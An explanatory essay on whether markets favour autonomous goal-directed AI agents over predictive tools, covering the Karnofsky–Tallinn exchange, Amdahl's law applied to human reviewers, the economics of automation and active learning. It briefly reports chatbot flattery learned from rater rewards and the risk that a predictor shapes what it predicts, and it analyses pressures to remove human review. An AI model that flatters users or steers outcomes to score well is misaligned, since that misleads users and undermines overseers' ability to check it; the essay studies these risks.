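# Whether economic incentives favour goal-directed AI agents over predictive models

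## What separates a goal-directed agent from a predictive model

A goal-directed agent is an artificial intelligence (AI) system that chooses actions by their expected effect on some outcome and carries them out. A predictive model is an AI system that developers train to estimate what is true or what comes next, without rewarding it for the effects of its answers. People then act on its estimates and advice. Since at least 2011, writers on AI have disagreed about which kind of system firms, researchers and buyers have reason to build. The answer matters for safety as well as commerce, because an agent's mistakes can take effect before anyone checks them, while a forecast has no effect until somebody uses it.

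Navigation software on a phone shows several routes with estimated times, and the driver picks one or ignores them all. A driverless taxi makes much the same calculation, then drives the chosen route itself. Both need a map, an estimate of the traffic and a way to rank routes. The obvious difference is who acts on the ranking. Two other differences are harder to see: how the developers produced the behaviour, and whether the system pursues any goal that lasts beyond the trip.

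### Choosing and predicting

AI researchers took their standard account of rational choice from economics. *Artificial Intelligence and the Economics of Decision-Making* (Naudé, 2023) describes it as a choice among lotteries. Each action leads to possible outcomes C₁, C₂, … with probabilities p₁, p₂, … that add up to one. A utility function U assigns each outcome a number, with higher numbers for outcomes the agent prefers. The expected utility of an action is the sum p₁U(C₁) + p₂U(C₂) + …, and a rational agent takes the action with the highest sum.

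Suppose the motorway to the airport takes 30 minutes on four days out of five and 80 minutes on the fifth, while the back road always takes 45. If utility is minus the number of minutes, the motorway scores 0.8 × (−30) + 0.2 × (−80) = −40 and the back road scores −45, so the maximiser takes the motorway. Now suppose check-in closes in an hour, and utility is 1 for arriving in time and 0 for arriving late. The motorway scores 0.8 and the back road scores 1, so changing only the utility function makes the maximiser take the back road.

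The sum includes only what the utility function measures. Naudé points out that the basic formula leaves out externalities, the costs a decision imposes on people who took no part in it, and that adding a term for them makes the optimum much harder to find.

A predictive model supplies the probabilities 0.8 and 0.2. Developers train it by comparing its estimates with past records and adjusting it to reduce the error. Suppose the model gives a probability p of a jam, and the penalty is the square of its error. If jams occur on one day in five, the average penalty is 0.2(1 − p)² + 0.8p², which is lowest at p = 0.2, the true frequency. Because the records already exist, no forecast can improve its score by changing the traffic.

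Goal-directed agents and predictive models are mathematically similar. Minimising an error is the same as maximising a utility with the sign reversed, as Naudé notes, so a predictor also maximises something. The difference is that an agent's utility measures the state of the world, while a predictor's error measures how well its answers match a record. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) defines a system as goal-directed if it prefers one outcome in its environment to another, all else being equal. A chess program meets this definition because it prefers winning to losing. An image classifier that learns only to match its data does not. But if its developers count mistakes about one class of image twice as heavily as mistakes about another, the classifier has acquired a preference and, on this definition, is slightly goal-directed.

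### Karnofsky's two steps

An early attempt to find the difference in a program's code appears in Karnofsky and Tallinn (2011), in *Phone conversation, 5/10/11*, an exchange that began on the telephone and ran on for six weeks by email. Holden Karnofsky had co-founded GiveWell, which evaluates charities. Jaan Tallinn, a programmer and co-founder of Skype, was defending the work of the Singularity Institute, a research group concerned with the dangers of advanced AI. Karnofsky wrote out in pseudocode how a very capable but harmless system might run:

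1. Build a utility function from the user's request.
2. For each possible action, predict the outcome from a fixed body of data.
3. Score that outcome with the utility function, and keep the action if it beats the best one so far.
4. When no actions remain, run the command `report($leading_action)`.

The last line opens a display modelled on Google Maps. It breaks the recommended action into parts and shows what would probably happen at different times and under different conditions. A user who dislikes the result can add a constraint and rerun the calculation, as a driver can insist on a certain road.

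A year later Karnofsky published a long critique of the institute, and the relevant part is available separately as *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2*. It reduces the program to two steps. Both the tool and the agent first calculate which action would maximise some parameter, given the existing data. The tool then summarises the calculation for a person, whereas the agent's second instruction is "Execute Action A". Tool AI, in this sense, computes and displays options and leaves a person to choose and act.

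A tool is therefore more than a predictive model, which is the function in step 2 of the pseudocode. The tool also needs a utility function to rank the actions, although that function lasts only as long as the user's request.

Karnofsky had two reasons for thinking that the calculation could be separated from the execution. The first came from existing software. IBM's Watson spoke its answers when it played the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, but its operators could just as easily have had it list the candidate answers with their scores. The second was a tentative intuition that intelligence consists of considering and scoring actions before doing any of them. If programmers can isolate that part, they can have the program display the results instead of acting on them. He also saw no reason to expect such a program to deceive its user, since it would not be programmed to score what the user did after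 reading the display.

Tallinn granted that a system of this kind was possible, but replied that a trivial "master" program could turn the tool into an agent by repeatedly querying it and carrying out whatever came back. Karnofsky conceded that this was probably right, but argued that people would not want to do it. Hooking a car up to Google Maps, he wrote, was "neither easy nor tempting to any reasonable person". The development of driverless cars has since weakened that judgement. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) lists route planning among the subgoals of a Waymo car. Tools and agents do differ in their code, but which one a firm chooses to build depends on its incentives.

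Karnofsky and Tallinn also disagreed about the prediction function itself, and never resolved it. Tallinn suspected that a sufficiently powerful predictor would contain goals of its own, such as maximising the probability that its answer is true. Karnofsky pictured a calculation much like the one humans do, but on better hardware. The pseudocode doesn't show who was right, because it names the function without specifying how it works.

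### Three properties that come apart

Goal-directed agents are hard to distinguish from predictive models partly because "agent" has no agreed definition. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel collect seven differing definitions from computer science. Under the definition in Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's 1995 textbook, anything that perceives its environment and acts on it is an agent, including a thermostat. In 1997, Franklin and Graesser required an agent to pursue "its own agenda". In 2023, Shavit and colleagues defined agents by actions that consistently advance goals over an extended period, without anyone having specified the behaviour in advance. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026), an experimental study of whom people blame when AI causes harm, reports no consensus on the definition but works around this by varying autonomy while keeping the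 complexity of the system's goals unchanged.

The question of incentives needs the same kind of separation, into autonomy, training on outcomes, and lasting goals.

Autonomy is how much a system does without a person approving each step. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel grade it from zero, where the system acts only as its principal dictates, to five, where it performs every task without oversight. In the middle of the scale, the system does most of the work and a person makes the critical decisions. Engineers say there is a "human in the loop" when a person must approve or carry out a step before the process continues.

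A system is trained on outcomes if its developers set it tasks, measured the results, and made the behaviour that led to good results more likely, rather than fitting it to records or writing its rules by hand. This describes how the system was made and doesn't determine how freely the finished system can act. For example, a program with no training at all can run a factory valve unattended.

A lasting goal is one that a system keeps pursuing across tasks, whatever its users currently ask. It differs from a difficult goal, though the two are easy to confuse. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel rate the Waymo car high on goal complexity because it balances safety, speed and passenger comfort, but its goal of reaching a given address ends when it arrives. AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go-playing program, learned partly by playing against itself and played every game to win, but it had no goals outside Go.

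Five systems, one of them imaginary, show how the properties combine.

| System | Autonomy | Training on outcomes | Lasting goals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weather model | None; people act on the forecast | No; developers fit it to past observations or write in the physics | None |
| Route planner | None; the driver chooses and drives | Little or none; programmers set the ranking rule | None; each request starts afresh |
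| Chatbot | Low; it replies when a user writes | Yes; human ratings and checkable answers | None intended; hard to rule out |
| Coding agent | High within a task | Yes; includes success at tasks done with software tools | None intended; hard to rule out |
| Hypothetical utility maximiser | Full | Not required; a programmer could write the utility function | Yes, by definition |

Chatbots are hard to place in Karnofsky's scheme. A chatbot looks like a tool because it produces text and people decide what to do with it. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel place ChatGPT-3.5, an early version of OpenAI's chatbot, at level two for autonomy because a person has to start each task and check the output. But its developers rewarded it for answers that raters liked. In *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?* (2026), Bengio attributes chatbots' notorious flattery to this practice, since agreeable text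 often scores better than true text. The reassurance that a system has no reason to mislead if it only displays information no longer holds when its training scores the reader's reaction.

### How present-day systems are trained and run

The chatbot and the coding agent in the table may well contain the same model. Developers build both in stages that draw on the two designs contrasted in the 2011 exchange.

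In pretraining, the first stage of training, developers give a language model an enormous quantity of text, mostly written by people, and adjust the model until it predicts well how each passage continues. This is prediction in the sense defined above, and Bengio and colleagues do not count the resulting model as goal-directed. But the text is full of people pursuing goals, and a model that can continue any of it can produce a schemer's letter as well as a physicist's lecture. The AI company Anthropic describes the result as a predictive model able to simulate many characters, including the helpful assistant that users meet.

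The next stage is reinforcement learning, in which the model learns by trial and error and behaviour that earns reward becomes more likely. Bengio distinguishes three uses of it. In the first, the model reasons in steps before answering a problem whose answer can be checked, and earns reward if the answer is right. In agentic training, the model operates software or deals with people, and the reward depends on completing the task. Alignment training rewards conduct that human raters approve of, or that another AI system predicts they would approve of. The learned behaviour remains after training ends and the rewards stop. Researchers call such systems goal-seeking because they are trained to compute the effects of their actions and select actions that achieve certain goals. Bengio adds that the term describes a mechanism and does not imply consciousness.

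According to heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026*, a news account of the international scientific assessment of that name, capability improvements come increasingly from refinement after pretraining. This refinement may mostly select and improve one of the characters that pretraining made available. Anthropic's *persona selection model* leaves open whether refinement also gives the system goals beyond producing plausible text.

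In daily use, the model becomes an agent through a scaffold, which is software that runs the model in a loop, gives it tools and memory, and turns its text into actions. A programming scaffold gives the model the user's request and a list of available commands. The model might respond with a command to run the test suite. The scaffold executes the command, appends the output to the input and calls the model again, repeating this until the model produces a message that ends the task or the loop reaches a limit. The scaffold is Tallinn's "master" program, now an ordinary commercial component. Bengio and colleagues observe that it works even on a model fresh from pretraining, because a model given a goal in its input returns roughly what a person with that goal would have written next.

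Autonomy is largely a setting in the scaffold, the software around the model. That software can require a person's approval before each command, and removing this requirement takes the person out of the loop. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel stress that one model can have very different profiles depending on its tools and environment. Memory matters too, since a model that keeps nothing between sessions is poorly placed to pursue anything for long. Training on outcomes, by contrast, changes the model itself, so its effects remain when the settings change.

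This arrangement preserves Karnofsky's separation between calculating and executing, since developers can still stop the process after the model proposes an action and before the scaffold performs it. But they cannot readily display the calculation. Karnofsky's tool would have shown a list of options with a score for each, whereas a neural network may plan implicitly. Bengio and colleagues give the example of a chess network that proposes a move at once, without searching through the alternatives. The person who approves a coding agent's next command has to judge it from the command itself and perhaps some written reasoning.

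### A difference of degree

No deployed system is a pure utility maximiser. Finite computation alone prevents it, since nobody can list and score every action open to a system in the real world. *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2* mentions in passing that one can fit a utility function to any set of actions after the fact. The test of goal-directedness is therefore whether a single stable function helps to predict what the system will do next.

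Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, tested something close to this distinction by looking at how models fail. A model that repeats the same wrong answer behaves as if it were pursuing the wrong goal, while one whose wrong answers keep changing is not pursuing any goal. The researchers generally put each question to a model at least 30 times and split its error into bias, the consistent part, and variance, the part that changed between attempts. They used science questions, programming tasks and questions about safety, with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family of open models. Variance made up a larger share of the error when the models reasoned for longer or took more actions. In a separate experiment, the team trained small models to imitate an optimiser, a procedure that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical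 surface. Larger versions learned the correct goal faster than they learned to pursue it consistently.

This is good evidence against language models being single-minded maximisers, but weaker evidence about what outcome training may yet produce. The models date from 2025, and the tasks had known right answers, so the experiments could not detect a hidden aim. The measure is also a proportion, which can rise while the total number of errors falls. Hägele and colleagues warn that where developers reward the wrong thing, consistent error could dominate as models improve. *An Investigation of Model Coherence* (2026), a later study, points towards greater consistency, at least in what models say. It found that leading models rarely contradict themselves when researchers sample their answers repeatedly, while models with narrow additional training often do. However, stated opinions are not goals,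 and *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) reports that no established method exists for reliably attributing goals to such systems. The entries in the last column of the table are therefore hedged.

In practice, the difference between agents and predictive models is therefore one of degree. Systems take more or fewer steps without approval, are trained more or less heavily on results, and have aims that end with the task or carry over beyond it. The claim that "incentives favour agents" is thus three claims, one for each difference. A firm may gain by removing the person who approves each step without gaining anything from a system with purposes of its own, so evidence for the first benefit is not evidence for the second.

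One view is that agents will displace tools because people must be paid to approve each of a tool's actions, and waiting for approval takes time. Another is that acting and learning from the results makes a system more intelligent, so agents will outcompete tools even where the buyer wants only an answer. Karnofsky expected tools to be the normal form of AI, while a related view expects bounded services, which are AI systems that each do one specified task within fixed limits of time, resources and scope. Others accept that markets will reward autonomy but deny that they will reward lasting goals, and dispute the argument that a rational system must have such goals. Bengio and colleagues believe that competition pushes towards agents, but want non-agentic AI to be built anyway.

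## Why agents may win by removing human labour and delay

The economic case for agents starts from the view that people want results and accept advice as a substitute, as the independent writer Gwern Branwen argues in the essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*. Advice leaves the buyer with work to do, and is sometimes out of date before the buyer can act on it. A stock tip that is good for a few microseconds is worthless to an investor who has to read it first. A driver uses a map to get somewhere, but would rather get there without driving. Karnofsky, by contrast, thought in 2011 that no reasonable person would want to connect a route planner to a car.

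An agent saves its owner labour and waiting time. Branwen expects buyers to prefer agents unless they are "considerably worse" than tools. Branwen also grants that regulation, fear of rare disasters and the danger of many systems failing together could slow or stop adoption, though the pressure to adopt agents would remain.

### Software that already acts without asking

Karnofsky had also argued that offering suggestions is the natural course for software. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Singularity Institute, responded with counterexamples in *Reply to Holden on ‘Tool AI’* (2012). A computer reallocates memory among its programs without asking the user for permission. A car adjusts its own fuel mixture and applies stability control while the driver steers. Factory robots move parts themselves, although workers could in principle move them by hand, guided by bracelets that blink to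 show where to reach.

Yudkowsky argues that people notice the small part of software that communicates with them and mistake it for the whole. Designers weigh the benefits of involving a human in a decision against the drawbacks, and they usually leave the person out. He found exceptions mostly where machines could not yet do part of the task, as when a mathematician suggests a route to a proof and a theorem-proving program follows it.

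These examples refute the claim that software naturally advises rather than acts, but they provide less evidence about replacing a lawyer or a purchasing manager. Engineers test a fuel controller over a known range of conditions before the car goes on sale, so they exercise their judgement once for millions of later actions, but a general-purpose agent meets situations that nobody tested. A fuel controller also doesn't need training on outcomes or a lasting goal, so its success is evidence of demand for autonomy but not for those other features.

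### Amdahl's law and the human reviewer

The argument about delay has an exact form from computer design. In 1967 Gene Amdahl, an engineer at IBM, criticised plans to speed up computing by joining many processors together. He argued that some of every program's work, which he called housekeeping, had to run in sequence. In *Validity of the single processor approach to achieving large scale computing capabilities*, he estimated that this work alone would limit the machine to between five and seven times the sequential speed, however many processors shared the rest. Later writers turned his verbal argument into the formula known as Amdahl's law.

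Let a job take one unit of time, and let f be the fraction of it that a machine can accelerate. The remaining 1 − f takes as long as before. If the machine makes its part s times faster, that part takes f/s, so the new total is (1 − f) + f/s. The speedup S is the old time divided by the new:

S = 1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

If a fraction f of a task becomes s times faster, the overall speedup S approaches 1/(1 − f) as s grows. Branwen treats the human overseer as the part that nobody can speed up. If a person accounts for half the time a decision takes, better software can at most double the speed.

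Suppose a job consists of nine hours of work that an AI can take over and one hour of human review, so the AI's share of the job is f = 0.9. If the AI does its share 100 times faster, the nine hours shrink to 5.4 minutes and the whole job takes 1.09 hours instead of 10. Making the AI another ten times faster would save less than five more minutes, while dropping the review would save an hour.

| Speed of the automatable part | Total with review | Total without review | Speedup from dropping the review |
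|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 10 hours | 9 hours | 1.1 times |
| 10 times faster | 1.9 hours | 0.9 hours | 2.1 times |
| 100 times faster | 1.09 hours | 0.09 hours | 12 times |
| 1,000 times faster | 1.009 hours | 0.009 hours | 112 times |

The reviewer works at the same pace in every row, but the gain from removing them rises from about a tenth more output to more than a hundred times as much. Branwen infers that a firm may eventually replace the person with an AI that is worse in many other ways. A firm that can run a job twelve times in the time one reviewed job used to take can discard some failures and still get more done, provided it can tell which runs failed.

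The formula assumes that each step starts only after the previous one ends. *Between Spark and Silicon* (2026), a paper on AI in chip design, points out that steps in real workflows overlap, so a reviewer can check the first part of a job while the machine produces the rest. In the example, overlapping could cut the 1.9 hours in the second row to little more than one hour. In the third row it saves at most the five minutes the machine runs, because the review still takes an hour.

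A firm can also hire more reviewers. Ten people can check ten jobs an hour, which clears a queue, but each job still takes an hour to check, and wages become the largest part of the cost. Recruitment also has limits. Branwen notes that the US Air Force struggled to hire and keep enough pilots to oversee its drones, and sees signs that operational pressure was leading those who remained to give approval without real scrutiny.

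Another objection is that the person may spend the hour on more than checking. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) uses Amdahl's formula but defines the slow part as the thinking that people must do about what is new in a task. Neither adding agents nor removing an approval step shortens that thinking. Firms would then use agents to do more routine work in the same time, but would solve unfamiliar problems only slightly faster. The paper's simulations illustrate this model and do not test it, but the distinction between checking and thinking about what is new matters when estimating how much of the hour a firm could remove.

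Human review can already hold back programming teams that use agents. *Harness engineering* (Lopopolo, 2026) describes a team at OpenAI that had Codex, the company's coding agent, write every line of an internal product. The team began with three engineers and merged roughly 1,500 sets of changes in five months. It estimated that writing the code by hand would have taken ten times as long. As output rose, people couldn't check the code fast enough, so the team made human review optional and had agents review one another's work, reasoning that "corrections are cheap, and waiting is expensive". Lopopolo adds that this would be irresponsible in a team producing less. The engineers still set the priorities and validated the outcomes, and for a time they spent every Friday cleaning up poor code.

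The gain looks smaller in ordinary use. In August 2026 Anthropic replaced human approval of each action with an automated check for most users of its coding agent. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), business customers who use the new mode complete about a quarter more changes. Even if removing approvals explains the whole difference, they had taken up only about a fifth of the time per change, which is far from the bottom row of the table. Some of the difference may also exist because keener users adopted the mode first.

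Removing approval steps does not necessarily remove the person supervising the agent. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* summarises an earlier Anthropic study, which found that experienced users let the agent run for longer but interrupted it more often during complex tasks. They had moved from approving steps to watching them. The agent no longer waits for approval, but the employer still pays for the time the person spends watching it.

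### A whole wage or part of one

Suppose a worker earns $60,000 a year and an assistant makes that worker 25 per cent more productive. If the amount of work is fixed, four workers can do what five did, so the employer saves $12,000 for each original worker and would pay at most that much for the assistant. A system that does the entire job could be worth up to $60,000. Mechanize, a company that builds simulated workplaces for training agents, sizes its market by adding up wages, which total about $18 trillion a year in the United States and $60 trillion worldwide. These sums are upper limits on what sellers could charge, and competition among them would push prices towards the cost of running the systems, leaving much of the saving to employers and their customers.

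In *The Turing Trap* (2022), the economist Erik Brynjolfsson argues that incentives already favour replacing workers more than is good for society. He distinguishes automation, which replaces people, from augmentation, which lets them do new things. Labour is the largest item in almost every company's budget, and managers often find it easier to cut costs than to expand a market. Automating an existing task is also easy to test, since the firm already knows what good performance looks like.

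Brynjolfsson adds that government policy also encourages firms to replace workers. He imagines two ventures that each use AI to make $1 billion in profit, one with a thousand employees and the other with none. Both may owe the same corporate tax, but only the first generates payroll taxes and income tax on wages. In 2021 the top US federal rate was 37 per cent on labour income and 20 per cent on long-term capital gains. Firms also spend too little on training, because a trained worker can take the skills to a competitor. He would tax labour and capital income equally, or even favour wages, and have the state provide or subsidise training. He would not ask officials to decide in advance which technologies help workers.

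Yet Brynjolfsson also believes that augmentation creates more value in the long run. If an inventor had automated every job in ancient Greece, the Greeks would have had leisure and free pottery, but nothing close to modern health or living standards. Whole jobs are also hard to automate. In a 2018 study of 950 occupations, he and two colleagues found none in which machine learning could perform every task. Today's agents can do far more, but an employer still saves a worker's full wage only if something else covers the tasks the agent can't do.

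Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson (2026), in *Building Pro-Worker Artificial Intelligence*, also blame poorly aligned incentives, along with path dependence and an ideology that favours automation. They consider nine policy directions, including tax reform and legal protection for workers' expertise. In the Brookings (2026) version, they say leading firms perceive a greater return from automation, but their evidence that firms neglect the alternative is anecdotal. The economist Joshua Gans, in *WTF is pro worker AI*, complains that their paper does not make clear what "pro-worker AI" is.

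The prospect of saving wages does not always favour agents over predictive models. A predictive model that scores loan applications can replace clerks, and an autonomous coding agent can multiply the output of one engineer. Employers have reason to buy whatever removes the most paid hours. That is often an autonomous system, since one that waits for approval needs a paid person to give it, but saving wages is no reason for them to want a system with lasting goals.

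*Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy* (Ide and Talamàs, 2023) compares autonomous and advisory AI in a formal model. People have limited time and differ in knowledge, and they can solve a problem if their knowledge exceeds its difficulty. Less knowledgeable people do routine work and take the problems they cannot solve to experts, which uses up the experts' time. Firms can rent computing power to run AI agents, which all have the same level of knowledge. An autonomous agent can do the work itself or advise, whereas a non-autonomous one can only advise.

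Computing power in the model is plentiful relative to human time. If AI may only advise, some computers stand idle because there are too few people to use the advice, so total output is strictly lower than with autonomous AI. The least knowledgeable workers do better with advisory AI, which helps them without competing for their jobs, while the most knowledgeable do better with autonomous AI, which takes over routine work for them. The difference in output follows largely from the assumptions that an AI agent works exactly as well as a person of equal knowledge and that a failed attempt produces no output but does no damage.

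### Carlsmith's three incentives

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith drew up a broader list in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022). It concerns systems that plan as goal-directed agents do and that also understand what gaining or losing power would mean for their plans. He gives three reasons why developers might build them:

1. They are useful. Selling a product or running a research programme consists largely of choosing actions by their likely results, and a system that cannot do this can take on only part of the work.
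2. They may be the cheapest to develop. Where training examples are scarce, it may be most efficient to train one general planner and then adapt it to each task.
3. They may be hard to avoid. Training a system intensively for some other purpose, such as predicting text, could produce internal planning that its designers neither intended nor detected.

Of these cases, only usefulness depends on buyers wanting a planner. Carlsmith compares the others to making wooden tables. If the cheapest wood is flammable, carpenters have an incentive to make flammable tables, even if customers would pay as much or more for fireproof ones.

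Carlsmith puts most weight on the usefulness of agents, with reservations. Translation and many other tasks don't seem to need planning, and specialised systems may need less of it. He also thinks people have a poor record of predicting that machines will need an ability because humans use it for the same task. A company might even assemble its strategic planning from simpler parts, with one system generating plans, another predicting earnings, a third judging legality, and people performing some of the steps. But as the other parts get faster, he expects the slower humans to hold the process back more and firms to feel pressure to automate their steps too.

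Planning in this sense does not require lasting goals. Carlsmith counts even AlphaGo as a planner. A firm could have all three incentives he describes and still prefer a system that stops pursuing its objective when the task ends.

### Where the conditions hold

The case for removing the reviewer holds only if review adds little value, no law requires it, and rivals are free to drop it.

Human review is worth paying for when the mistakes it catches would cost more than the reviewer's time and the delay. Its value varies even within one product. Anthropic reports that users approved nearly every request to run a single command but rejected about two in five of the plans the agent proposed. A firm could stop requiring approval for single commands at little loss and still have good reason to keep it for plans. Anthropic also recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems.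 But Branwen warns that reviewers lose their skill as they come to rely on the machine, until they introduce more mistakes than they correct.

A firm may also drop a review that is valuable to others. In *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) argue that the cost of automating work is falling quickly, while the cost of checking it remains tied to human time. It then becomes rational for a firm to deploy AI without checking its work, because the firm keeps the gains while others bear part of the risk. The first assumption therefore requires only that review add little value for the firm that pays for it. But Catalini and colleagues observe that early AI products spread where people could check the output in seconds, such as chat, images and short code. Removing such a quick check saves almost nothing, so the pressure to remove review is strongest on long tasks.

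Law can remove the competitive advantage altogether. If a statute requires a qualified person to make a decision, as is common in prescribing medicine and auditing accounts, a firm cannot lawfully undercut its rivals by leaving that person out. Where no such rule exists, the faster and cheaper product tends to win unless customers can judge quality, in which case some will pay extra for work that a named person has checked.

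All three conditions hold for the internal functions of machines and software, spam filtering, online ad placement, fast electronic trading within exchange rules, and software projects with good automated tests and easily reversed changes. Customer service and routine office paperwork meet them in part, because most errors are minor but a few, involving refunds, contracts or disclosures, are serious. Medicine, auditing, court judgments and the control of critical infrastructure mostly fail them, either because of legal requirements or because a single mistake can do so much harm. Firms in those fields still have strong reasons to automate the nine hours of work, but much less reason to give up the hour of review.

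## Why agents may win by learning better

Branwen's *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* argues that agents will be more intelligent than tools as well as saving labour, so even a buyer who only wants a good answer would do better with an agent. Learning involves choices about which examples to study, how long to work on each, which experiment to run next and how to design the learning program itself. A system that makes these choices well should predict better than one given fixed data and a fixed procedure. If so, Karnofsky's tool would be at a disadvantage even where the law requires a person to make the decision.

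### Ten questions instead of a thousand

The clearest case comes from active learning, in which a machine-learning system chooses which examples to have labelled. Suppose a substance is harmless below some dose and toxic above it. Doses run from 0 to 1, and the task is to locate the threshold to within 0.001. A passive learner receives random doses, each labelled "harmless" or "toxic", and can only place the threshold somewhere between the highest harmless dose and the lowest toxic one. With n examples, neighbouring doses lie about 1/n apart, so narrowing the gap to 0.001 requires on the order of 1,000 examples.

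An active learner starts by asking about 0.5. If the answer is "toxic", the threshold lies in the lower half and the next question is about 0.25. Every answer halves the interval, so ten questions reduce it to 1/1,024, just under 0.001. In general, to reach an error of ε, the passive learner needs a number of examples proportional to 1/ε, and the active learner a number proportional to log(1/ε). Branwen takes this result from a 2010 survey by Burr Settles. For an error of one in a million, the active learner needs 20 questions and the passive learner about a million examples.

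The passive learner wastes most of its data, because once it knows that 0.6 is toxic, a label for 0.9 adds nothing. But the example favours the active learner, since the labels are never wrong and there is only one threshold to find. One wrong label near the start would make it search the wrong half of the range from then on, so in practice an active learner has to request some labels more than once. For adaptive experiments in statistics, Branwen cites possible gains of 50 per cent or more over simple designs, which is useful but far less than a hundredfold gain.

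Halving an interval is also a fixed rule that takes only a few lines of code. It needs no training on outcomes, and the program stops after the tenth answer. Whether the program acts on the world depends on where the labels come from. If a laboratory has already tested a thousand doses, the program looks up ten records, but if nobody has tested any, each question requires a new experiment.

### The superset argument

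Branwen also gives a short proof that agents can do no worse than tools. An agent can match a tool by only answering, and it can do better by acting where acting helps. The proof rests on the mathematical fact that the best member of a set is at least as good as the best member of any subset.

This is true of the best possible agent and the best possible tool, but developers get whatever their training finds. Branwen therefore adds that the agent needs enough data to learn to stop acting where action is useless, and a long enough future for exploration to be worthwhile. Strictly, the guarantee holds only with unlimited data and training. Branwen also concedes that agents are harder to build and can take much more computation to train.

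The proof also assumes that a better score means better knowledge, but an agent that can influence what it predicts may score well by making the world more predictable. Branwen mentions this danger when discussing "oracles", systems that only answer questions.

A recent experiment shows how an extra option can fail to help. In *AlphaBet*, Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to forecast news events by searching an archive of articles. One version could also carry a notebook from each forecast date to the next. It could have ignored the notebook, so by the superset argument it should have done at least as well as the version without one. It did slightly worse on every measure, though the differences were small enough to be due to chance. Ye and colleagues suggest that their training did not reward the model for writing notes that helped later forecasts.

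However, agents can learn when to stop searching. In *Do Your Own Research*, Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues (2026) trained another forecasting model that ran its own web searches. During training, its attempted searches fell from 3.8 to 2.25 per question and its stated probabilities became more accurate.

### From AlphaGo to language models

Branwen's best-known example is AlphaGo. DeepMind first trained it to predict the next move in records of human games, which produced a predictive model that played at professional strength. The program then played against itself, was rewarded for winning, and became stronger than any human. During self-play, it encountered positions that did not appear in the human records.

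Prediction alone had left gaps in what Go programs learned. In a Go tactic called a ladder, one player chases the other's stones diagonally across the board. Good players don't continue a ladder that is bound to fail, so a program that has studied only their games may respond badly when an opponent continues one. A program can learn what to do by blundering into many ladders itself. Branwen makes a similar point about robots. A record of random arm movements would contain almost no successful grips, so a robot has to try its best movement, see what happens and adjust.

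But self-play in Go does not require acting in the outside world. The rules are known exactly, so a computer can simulate every game, and losing a game uses up only computing time. A robot gripping unfamiliar objects has no perfect simulator.

Branwen did not predict in the original essay that pretraining alone would produce very general language models before anyone had trained them to act. Branwen later added that the danger of planning inside a tool had seemed "mostly theoretical" until GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 text predictor, proved so good at imitating agents. In the current version, Branwen calls reinforcement learning "a terrible way to learn anything complex from scratch", but defends it as the least bad way to learn to control something complex.

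Developers then added reinforcement learning for reasoning and long tasks. *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* (2025) describes this as a move from imitating human reasoning to rewarding success. It warns that models trained this way often learn fragile shortcuts, because faulty reasoning can still reach a right answer.

Researchers disagree about how much ability this training adds. *Post-Training with Policy Gradients* (2026) cites some work in which it genuinely improved the model, and other work in which it mostly made the model more likely to give good answers it could already produce. The paper also proves that, in the worst case, improving significantly on the original model may take exponentially many checks of its answers. If the model never produces a right answer, the training has nothing to reward. AlphaGo, too, had learned from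 human games before it started playing against itself.

Ben West (April 2023), in *Can we evaluate the "tool versus agent" AGI prediction?*, asked readers of the Effective Altruism Forum whether Karnofsky's or Branwen's forecast had fared better. JP Addison answered that both were fairly wrong. AI had become far more general than supporters of tools expected but remained "extremely non-agentic", which surprised Addison. Daniel Kokotajlo replied that development was heading towards agents by default. He said he would be very wrong if, five years later, the leading systems were still basically autocomplete and could not take long series of actions without a person. On LessWrong, a commenter in *Can we evaluate the tool versus agent AGI prediction* credited Karnofsky with sort of foreseeing generative AI but thought Branwen's prediction was "winning out in the end".

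Coding agents have since confirmed Kokotajlo's expectation about long series of actions. But the LessWrong commenter's reason was that developers saw great economic value in turning predictors into agents. That reason supports the argument about labour and delay, but doesn't settle whether agents also learn better.

### Whether prediction and agency can be separated

Another participant in the 2023 debate, RobertM, called the distinction between tools and agents basically confused. He argued that a system whose plans are good enough to steer events must be aiming at something, regardless of who carries the plans out. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves a narrower claim, that an agent able to achieve a wide range of goals with several steps must have learned to predict its environment. The paper defines a world model as an estimate of the probability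 that a given action in a given state leads to a given next state.

The proof shows how to recover these probabilities from the agent's choices. Suppose a robot has a lever that opens a door 70 per cent of the time, and it must choose whether to aim for the door to open at most r times or more than r times in its next 100 pulls. A perfect agent picks "more than r" when r is 69 or lower and "at most r" when r is 70 or higher, because those results are more likely. An observer can vary r to find where the choice switches, and so learn the probability without touching the lever.

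Real agents are imperfect. Suppose an agent's chance of success falls short of the best possible by at most a fraction δ, for all goals with up to n steps. The error in the recovered probability is then at most

√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

For the lever, with δ = 0, the bound is about 0.065 when n = 101 and 0.0065 when n = 10,001. An agent that succeeds at longer goals must therefore contain a more accurate model. This does not hold for agents whose goals concern only the immediate result of their next action. Richens and colleagues proved that such an agent can perform its task perfectly even when nothing about the probabilities can be inferred from its behaviour.

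The theorem assumes a world with finitely many states and fixed rules, in which every state can be reached from every other. It also assumes that the agent sees the whole state and never acts at random. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes these last two assumptions. For agents that act at random, the new proof requires δ below one half and gives a less accurate estimate. Both proofs require a finite world with fixed rules, so neither covers an economy or a war.

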